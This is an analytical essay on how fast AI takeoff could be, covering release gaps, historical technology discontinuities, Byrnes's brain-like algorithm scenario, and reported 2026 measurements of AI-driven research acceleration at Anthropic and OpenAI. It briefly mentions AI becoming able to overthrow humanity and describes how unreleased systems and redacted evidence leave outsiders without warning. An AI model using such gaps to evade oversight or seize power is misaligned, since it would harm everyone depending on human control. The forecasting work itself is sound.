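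Davidson's reason was the number of copies of a model a company could run on its training chips. He estimated that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on about 300,000 tasks at once, and a model two generations later on about a hundred times as many. If that later model matched an average OpenAI researcher, the company could go from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions. He thought AI could then take less than a year to become able to overthrow humanity easily. He didn't expect the workforce to multiply overnight, though, because weaker systems would already have sped up research.

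That early help keeps the slope from changing all at once. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and takes over another 10% of all tasks every three months, while running and checking it takes 5% of the time people used to need. The pace of research rises from 1.9 times its original level to 2.3, 3, 4.2, 6.9 and finally 20 times. If AI had been no help until it could do everything, the pace would have gone from 1 to 20 in one step. Even with early help, the pace nearly triples in the last three months, when AI takes over the same share of tasks as in each earlier quarter.

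### Models released eight weeks apart

Suppose AI is improving 26 times as fast as before, the average speed needed to make three years of progress in six weeks. A developer improves its best system a little every day but releases a model only every eight weeks. Between two releases, the system would make 26 × 8 = 208 weeks, or four years, of progress at the old pace. Customers would see what looked like a huge jump, while the developer's own staff could have tested every stage in between.

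| Time between releases | Progress between them at 5 times the old pace | At 26 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 days | 26 days |
| 1 week | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| 8 weeks | 40 weeks | 4 years |
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 13 years |

The developer would have to release a model about every two days to keep the steps between models as small as they used to be. With releases eight weeks apart, there is a one in four chance that none falls within a given six-week period. If none does, the public could go from near-human systems to superhuman ones without seeing any model from the acceleration phase.

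Competition could fill in some of the missing steps. If five developers each released a model every eight weeks, at evenly spaced times, a new one would appear every 11 days, with about ten months of progress between consecutive releases. But this works only if all five have sped up equally. If one company has automated its research and the others haven't, the others' models will keep following the old trend and give outsiders no sign of the faster progress.

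A company can also keep a system to itself, as Anthropic has done with some of its models. Regulators would then see a jump, while the company's engineers would see a steep but continuous rise. Even access to the intermediate systems might not help outsiders much. If an outside evaluation took eight weeks, the system it described would be behind the newest one by what used to be four years of progress.

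### Large ideas and smooth curves

Progress tends to look smooth when it comes from many small improvements, because no single one matters much. But past progress in AI software may have come mostly from a few large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small experiments to the scale of 2023 models and found that two changes made up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data.

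So few ideas could produce such a smooth trend because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so developers gained the benefit gradually as they bought more chips. In experiments, the advantage was about 8-fold at the lower of two performance levels and 29-fold at the higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017, but this is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as only weak evidence against using past progress to predict future progress.

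AI companies could scale up a new learning method faster than they did the transformer. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of that delay to scaling up. The companies have since built the data centres, so they could quickly give a promising new method enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. If the method's advantage also grew with scale, the first full-sized run could produce gains that took years with the transformer. This would be a real jump in capability, visible even to the engineers.

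The gain from a discovery might still arrive in stages. Developers would normally try the new method in small runs first, and early code often uses chips inefficiently. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that optimising such code could make a hasty first version about 20 times more efficient. That work would spread some of the gain over the months after the discovery.

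Training runs also make progress step-like, because a developer gets a new base model only when a run ends. Fine-tuning adds smaller steps in between. A model's ability usually grows during the run, but those intermediate stages are visible only if the developer saves copies along the way and tests them.

### One gain on three scales

The same progress can look flat, steady or sudden depending on how people measure it. Suppose each new system fails at half as many tasks as the one before, and every job consists of 50 tasks picked at random. AI can fully automate a job only if it can do all 50. A benchmark measures the share of tasks the system can do, while a logarithmic index rises by 10 points whenever failures halve.

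| System | Benchmark score | Logarithmic index | Jobs AI can do completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | almost none |
| B | 90% | 110 | 0.5% |
| C | 95% | 120 | 8% |
| D | 97.5% | 130 | 28% |
| E | 98.8% | 140 | 53% |

From C to E, the benchmark score rises by less than four points, so progress seems to be ending. The index rises in a straight line, and the share of jobs AI can do completely grows from about one in thirteen to more than half.

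Real jobs share many of the same tasks, which can make the change more abrupt. If nearly every office job requires noticing one's own mistakes, and AI can't do that, it may be unable to fully automate any of them. Once it learns to, thousands of occupations could become automatable at about the same time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a broader version of this argument, based on how much more people can do than chimpanzees despite sharing most of their DNA. It suggests that general intelligence might have a critical threshold, so that a machine becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

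A missing skill can improve gradually. AI might notice half of its mistakes, then three quarters, then nearly all. Capability would then rise smoothly, and only the number of jobs that AI could do without help would jump. Someone who tracked the missing skill could see the jump coming.

Measured software progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and discovered nothing since, but had trained larger and larger models. Their software would seem to get more efficient every year compared with the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it wouldn't have improved at all compared with the 2017 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the same sequence of models can show exponential software progress against one baseline and none against another.

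### AI Impacts' search for historical jumps

AI Impacts, a research project, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to see how common they are. Several people contributed to this work over at least four years (AI Impacts, *Historical Continuity of Progress*, 2019). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises what they found in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the performance of chess programs.

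The researchers extrapolated each trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve. When something beat the previous record, they calculated how many years that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and counted ten years or more as a discontinuity. Grace called a discontinuity "robust" if she judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

Ten events produced robust discontinuities, with progress jumping more than a century ahead of the earlier trend, and five more produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for the jump to be clear. Nuclear weapons are among the ten largest. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500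 times as powerful as TNT.

Some of the jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic, and their speed had been rising gradually for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early planes could fly only hundreds of feet. By the time one could fly the 1,600 miles nonstop, planes were so much faster that a single flight raised the record about fourfold.

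The first intercontinental missiles were similar. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could plausibly have predicted this. People watching only the speed record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning.

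These counts don't give the odds of a jump in AI. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but the share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose many of the trends expecting to find discontinuities. Discover Magazine reported that AI Impacts offered the public $50 to $500 for strong examples. Jumps were also more common in features such as ship size than in measures of overall performance. Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

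The results also depend on the curve the researchers expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend based on British warships. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that continued that acceleration. Forecasters could disagree about AI in a similar way, since one who already expects faster-than-exponential growth will see a smaller jump than one who extrapolates an exponential trend.

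AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity requires a jump of at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so the whole acceleration phase might not count as one. A three-year jump would be too small even if AI made it in six weeks and nobody saw anything in between. AI would have to improve 65 times as fast as before for releases eight weeks apart to differ by ten years of progress. A history of few discontinuities is therefore weak evidence against a very fast takeoff.

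The study's findings about growth rates are more relevant. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987, for example, physicists found a material that superconducts at over 90 kelvin, far above earlier records, and by 1988 the record had reached about 125. Grace suggests that a jump may be a sign that more fast progress is coming, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

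### Byrnes's "Foom and Doom"

AI could still be an exception to the historical pattern. Grace (2015) lists several reasons people expected a jump: a single insight can greatly improve software, nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, and intelligence may depend on a few simple ingredients.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never become superhuman across the board. He thinks they get most of their ability from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to existing human knowledge but not far beyond it. He expects someone to eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, which will become superhuman very soon after people first take it seriously.

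Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. Its basic design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design allowed people to invent farming, science and computers, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He guesses that a human-level machine with a similar algorithm could be trained and run on a single gaming graphics card.

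Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before the new method looks useful. It would have to compete with language models that already write and program well, so it would get little attention until it could do things they can't. And because it wouldn't get human knowledge by imitation, it would have to learn to understand the world for itself. He thinks anything that could stop it from becoming superhuman would have stopped it before it looked useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player but very little more to go far beyond it.

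Byrnes therefore puts the remaining research at 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions for a similar gap in the AI 2027 scenario. He expects it to take between zero and two years. At the short end, a single training run could take a system from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman, perhaps within a week. This wouldn't require AI to improve itself, although self-improvement could shorten the process further.

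Outsiders might get even less warning over these two years than during the six-week acceleration phase. Byrnes doubts that developers would release any of the intermediate systems. They wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips, and their engineers could spend their time making a much better version instead of preparing the current one for customers. Tens of thousands of groups might be able to train such a system, so watching the largest data centres would reveal little. He thinks even a deliberate effort to slow down would gain months at most.

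This scenario differs from the two-stage one. Language models could automate a lot of work beforehand, but their progress wouldn't cause the final rise. Like early aeroplanes, the new method would improve unnoticed while an older technology held the record.

### Whether a weaker version would come first

People who expect continuity reply that developers would find a poor version of the new algorithm before a good one. Developers could run the poor version on huge clusters to make up for its inefficiency, and perhaps combine it with language models. It might then automate much of AI research a year or more before anyone could train a superhuman system on a graphics card. Its effects would look like part of the existing trend, even though the algorithm was new.

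Evolution gives some support to this reply. The brain evolved through small changes, and most of them probably had to be useful at the time, which suggests that partial versions of the algorithm work. But engineers might not discover the parts in the same order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in place, even though cruder engines worked long before the modern one existed.

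Byrnes also considers an objection he associates with Paul Christiano, that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. To those who expect slow progress even after the discovery, he replies that something specific would have to let the method do impressive work but keep it from becoming superhuman despite hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think what that could be.

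Slow improvement in the algorithm's efficiency could make the path look continuous if the first useful version needs a thousand times as much computing as the brain. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that developers usually get close to the best possible efficiency quickly. Drawing on Gundlach and colleagues, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. He doesn't consider the comparison with language models strong evidence, and it supports his conclusion only if the new method needs little computing. Language models had most of their core algorithm by 2018 but took years of larger training runs to become widely useful. If Byrnes's guess of one graphics card is thousands of times too low, a new method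 might need a similar period of scaling up, although today's data centres would shorten it.

Astral Codex Ten predicts that a new method would most likely begin where language models stopped and continue at the same rate. AI companies have little reason to gamble on one while larger models keep getting better. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already knew, then scale up whichever worked. This is plausible if the big companies make the discovery. Byrnes worries more about researchers who experiment with small models, publish their results, and have no reason to wait until language models stall.

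Language models have come further than Steven Byrnes would have guessed. In an early 2026 interview about the takeoff he considers most likely, he withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau", since they could keep improving in some ways while remaining weak in others. He still thinks they can't keep building new concepts on top of one another as people have for thousands of years. He expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job losses, so widespread automation by language models would count against his forecast. But when the interviewer suggested unemployment of 10% or 20% as a test, Byrnes declined to commit to a number.

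## What 2026 measurements show about acceleration so far

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the first evidence of takeoff should appear inside the companies that build it, well before mass unemployment. Their models should be improving at a faster rate, and AI should be responsible for a large and growing share of the speedup. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of whether this was happening at Anthropic, and OpenAI published figures about its own research.

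### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

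METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The main public evidence is a benchmark index. Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by combining scores from many benchmarks. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which can include unreleased models. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5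 to 2.8.

Three unreleased models contributed to that result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. They matter because the results from the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with a large model called Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged rate. Before METR added its newest data, Anthropic's estimate was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

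The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
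| Anthropic's earlier AECI estimate | 1.7 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading, with a one-off jump for Mythos | 1.4 |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case some of the past year's gain was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals, which would make the rivals' scores a poorer guide to capability.

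Ord's objection is that Mythos came from a much bigger training run. Such a run usually brings a one-off jump, and a company can't keep making its runs several times bigger every few months. Todd made a similar point in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, soon after Mythos Preview appeared. He noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested it was about five times larger.

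Anthropic's figures from that period are compatible with this. Its AECI scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead, while Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only about one point above it. If AI had by then made all of Anthropic's research much faster, Opus 4.7 would probably have been further above the trend too.

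Luisa Rodriguez, discussing the dispute on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also gives the reply of the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He points out that the benchmark trend was the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

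Progress in Anthropic's models on tasks with clear answers has therefore probably sped up by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. Benchmarks can't settle how much faster the models are improving at work that is harder to grade.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's training compute has kept growing, but METR is confident that this doesn't explain the acceleration, because the compute hasn't been growing any faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But Rodriguez reports that those causes can't explain why it has lasted so long.

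METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be multiplying its pace by about 1.7. Keeping the 80% but using METR's lower and upper figures for the total speed-up gives multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.1.

The effect on software progress must be larger than the effect on overall progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and computing power each supplied half of the earlier progress. If so, and if computing power kept growing at the same rate, the pace of software progress would have to triple for the overall pace to double.

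The timing is consistent with AI having played an important role in the acceleration. Anthropic's scores began rising faster around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also described how Claude helped. One told METR that colleagues had found promising directions by giving it ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked. But a new generation of models could have been better at both coding and benchmarks without the coding agents having caused the higher scores.

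So far, AI mostly assists people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Anthropic's figures suggest the same. Claude led almost none of the company's AI research in early 2026 but about a quarter of it by August, with people supervising. If AI finished that quarter instantly and gave no other help, the speed-up would be only 1.33 by the formula 1/(1 − *f*). To reach 1.7, AI would also have to make people considerably faster at the rest.

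### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose which of them depended heavily on removed evidence.

Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another team might have attributed 40% of the acceleration to AI from the same material. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 1.25, even if the overall pace had doubled.

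The analysis of bottlenecks is also missing. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic may have some of the data that Ho and Whitfill found lacking, but outsiders can't use it to estimate how easily research labour can replace chips.

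Even if it is correct, a finding of no bottleneck would apply only to research at roughly its current speed. A company might have enough chips to test the ideas its staff and AI assistants produce now, but too few if they produced 20 times as many.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to its safety policy.

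One threshold in that policy is AI speeding up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that it hadn't reached this twofold speedup. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

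In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

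Anthropic's agreement makes it less likely that METR misunderstood the data. But both started from the same internal records and largely the same index, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report productivity gains much larger than a factor of 2. Those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that.

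METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that employees put little effort into. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Even if employees' answers were honest and accurate, they would not measure the pace of AI progress. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and doesn't help with the rest, the whole job goes only about twice as fast. Employees may also be counting extra tools, charts and experiments that nobody would have bothered with before and that contribute little to the next model.

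In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate how the extra code affects researchers' output. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that each line of code is as useful and concise as before. Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

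Asking people what they would give up to keep using AI may be more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November) includes a survey that asked this. To keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

If they would give up at most 40%, a team of 60 with the agents is worth about as much as a team of 100 without them. Having the agents is then equivalent to having about 1.7 times the staff, far less than 12 times. Davidson and Houlden's median exponent of 0.3 allows for shared computing power and duplicated work. At that exponent, 12 times the research labour would roughly double the pace of software progress, but 1.7 times would raise it by only about 17%.

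The trade is hypothetical, and respondents may have imagined losing their least useful colleagues or falling back on slightly older agents. But it lets them compare AI with something whose value they know, whereas few people can picture doing their current job at a twelfth of the speed.

### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI also measured how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

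Success varied greatly with the kind of work.

| Task | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Agents are best at watching and explaining, and worst at several tasks that contribute directly to building the next model. Their failures also take up people's time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people have to correct.

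The rising success rates might also reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learned which tasks suited an agent and stopped giving it the others, its success rate would rise without any improvement in the model. But the figures would understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder tasks.

People still supply most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers credited people with every core idea they named. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes a slight change by GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Some researchers who work on initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea only started to work well after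 Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later training and safety monitoring still credited all the ideas to people.

These few recollections about two models are weak evidence that AI's role is growing, but they concern the part of research that coding figures leave out. A researcher also told OpenAI that he had no confidence people would keep their advantage in choosing ideas for long.

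The amount of work agents do has grown much faster than their success rate. In May, the agents ran for the equivalent of half a working day per researcher each day, and by October they ran for 5.7 working days. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September.

OpenAI's models have not improved nearly that fast. The company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's public index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the two periods overlap, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a true speed-up factor. In September, OpenAI had warned in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress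 probably wouldn't rise as fast as the figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

The published figures cannot establish why Anthropic doubled its pace while OpenAI sped up only a little. Anthropic may have been catching up, as the analysis with all developers suggests, or it may have found better ways to use AI in research. The companies also calculate their own indexes, so a point on one may not represent the same gain as a point on the other.

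AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, based on how well different curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented that method without help from AI. The acceleration METR measured came later, since its baseline runs to October 2025 and so already includes the first year of reasoning models.

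### Longer tasks and messier work

The best-known evidence for rapid progress is METR's chart of task length, which shows a recent doubling time of about four months. *METR Time Horizons* describes this as growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027.

This is because companies once used only a small part of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part much faster than their total supply of chips. Once it takes up a large part of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If this explanation is right, some of the recent speed-up came from shifting computing power to reinforcement learning and can't continue.

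METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models' abilities on tasks that a computer can check are still improving exponentially, but their judgement is weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

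Designing useful evaluations is a routine part of AI research. It takes a sense of what nobody has measured yet and why it matters, and there is no answer key to train models on. The result therefore fits Reed's suspicion that research judgement will be slow to automate, although it comes from a small set of tasks.

Anthropic's models have improved unevenly on an internal test of how well AI could substitute for the company's researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 then scored 50.3%, and the later, unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%.

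In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam says he thinks charts of task length badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares forecasts with new data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the ones AI can complete are much shorter. He also finds that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

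His choice of 80% matters because AI may be quickly getting better at sometimes finishing long tasks while only slowly becoming reliable at short ones. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of tasks that took people two to four hours, and in October they succeeded on 35% of tasks that took four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Doubling every four months would have increased it about 3.4-fold, and OpenAI's categories are too broad to confirm or rule that out.

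Which success rate matters depends on how easily someone can check the result. If a developer can run 20 attempts at making a program faster and time each one automatically, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time is very useful. If a researcher has to spend a day finding out whether an experiment was sound, the same agent may take more time than it saves. Fully automated research would include both kinds of task.

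METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't challenge most of Naam's argument about messy work. METR measured well-specified tasks, and Naam used little of Anthropic's data because he thought the company hadn't released enough detail. But if AI can double the pace of progress while still being unreliable at messy tasks, that unreliability doesn't prove the feedback is weak.

Naam has also estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. METR's result bears more directly on this estimate, because a larger measured contribution from AI reduces how much stronger the feedback still has to get. METR's figure was well above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and several forecasters have since brought their dates forward. But METR measured how much AI is helping now, while the strength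 of the feedback depends on how much more it will help after each further improvement, which one estimate of the current pace can't show.

Cunningham and colleagues' September paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement is harder to test against METR's findings. Anthropic's acceleration has lasted about a year, and METR saw nothing likely to stop it in the next year, which is some evidence against the brief growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues warned about. But METR measured the acceleration on easily checked tasks, which the paper's theory predicts would speed up first. The paper also distinguishes the narrow skills that improve AI from the broad ones that matter elsewhere, and that distinction hasn't been refuted because nobody has shown that the broad skills have sped up as much.

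One of OpenAI's results fits their account less well. They expected large early gains in making finished models run faster, but OpenAI's agents fail most often at writing code for running models. The explanation may be that an agent can find a valuable improvement when someone has set up the problem and the test, but can't yet manage the whole assignment alone.

### From a factor of two to a phase of weeks

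A gap that would take AI three years to cross at the old pace would take 18 months at twice that pace and a year at three times, the top of METR's range. To cross it in six weeks, progress would have to average 26 times the old pace. The shortfall is no smaller for software alone. Doubling total progress implies roughly a threefold speed-up in software, but with returns to research of 1.25 to 2, Davidson and Houlden's model needed an initial speed-up of 20 to 34 times.

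That gap doesn't refute the scenario, because the acceleration phase begins only after AI can do nearly all research, which today's systems can't do. Automating half of research tasks would only double the pace, because most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks. Someone who expects a six-week acceleration phase in 2028 and someone who expects research to stall at 80% automation could both have predicted a speed-up of about 2x in 2026.

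A line through Anthropic's scores for the past year gives only an average factor, and we could learn more from how the factor changes. It might have jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, or it might have climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8. There are too few models to distinguish these two cases easily. The successive estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 don't distinguish them either, because the difference between the estimates is small compared with METR's confidence interval.

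Over the past year, the factor rose from 1 to about 2 while Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress. That rise can be described as adding 1 or as doubling. The table starts from a factor of 2 and shows how much depends on whether the factor keeps rising by 1, keeps doubling, or stays at 2.

| What further progress does to the factor | Time until it reaches 26 | Progress by then, in years at the old pace |
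|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it stays at 2 | never | |
| Each two years' worth adds 1 | about 5 years | 48 |
| Each two years' worth doubles it | about 16 months | 7.4 |

These rows are illustrations, and METR's published evidence doesn't favour any one of them over another. Even in the fastest row, AI makes more than seven years' worth of progress before it is improving fast enough to cross a three-year gap in six weeks. If systems capable of near-human automation are closer than that, the acceleration phase would start more slowly and take longer, unless automating the last research tasks suddenly increased the pace.

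## How takeoff speeds and published scenarios are compared

Forecasters measure takeoff speed in different ways, so two who agree on how fast AI will improve, and when, can still disagree about whether takeoff is fast. One may count the weeks between near-human and superhuman systems while the other looks at the world economy. Others measure the time between named milestones, or how many years' worth of progress happen in a single year.

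### Minutes, months or decades

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes these classes in a page for AI Impacts and notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous.

A takeoff lasting weeks falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate classes. At six weeks, or about a month and a half, the acceleration phase would be at the very bottom of the moderate class, if it belongs there at all. A forecaster who measured the same events from partial automation would get more than two years, which is clearly moderate.

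Elapsed time helps in judging whether a parliament could pass a law, or an outside evaluator could finish a report, before takeoff ended. But it doesn't measure how much AI changed in that time. A six-week takeoff gets the same label whether AI advances by one year's worth of progress or ten.

### Doubling the world economy

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

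Kokotajlo searched estimates of past output for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. He found two. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and had probably never before doubled within 24,000 years, although records from that period are sparse. By this test, a fast takeoff would have precedents, though both are thousands of years old.

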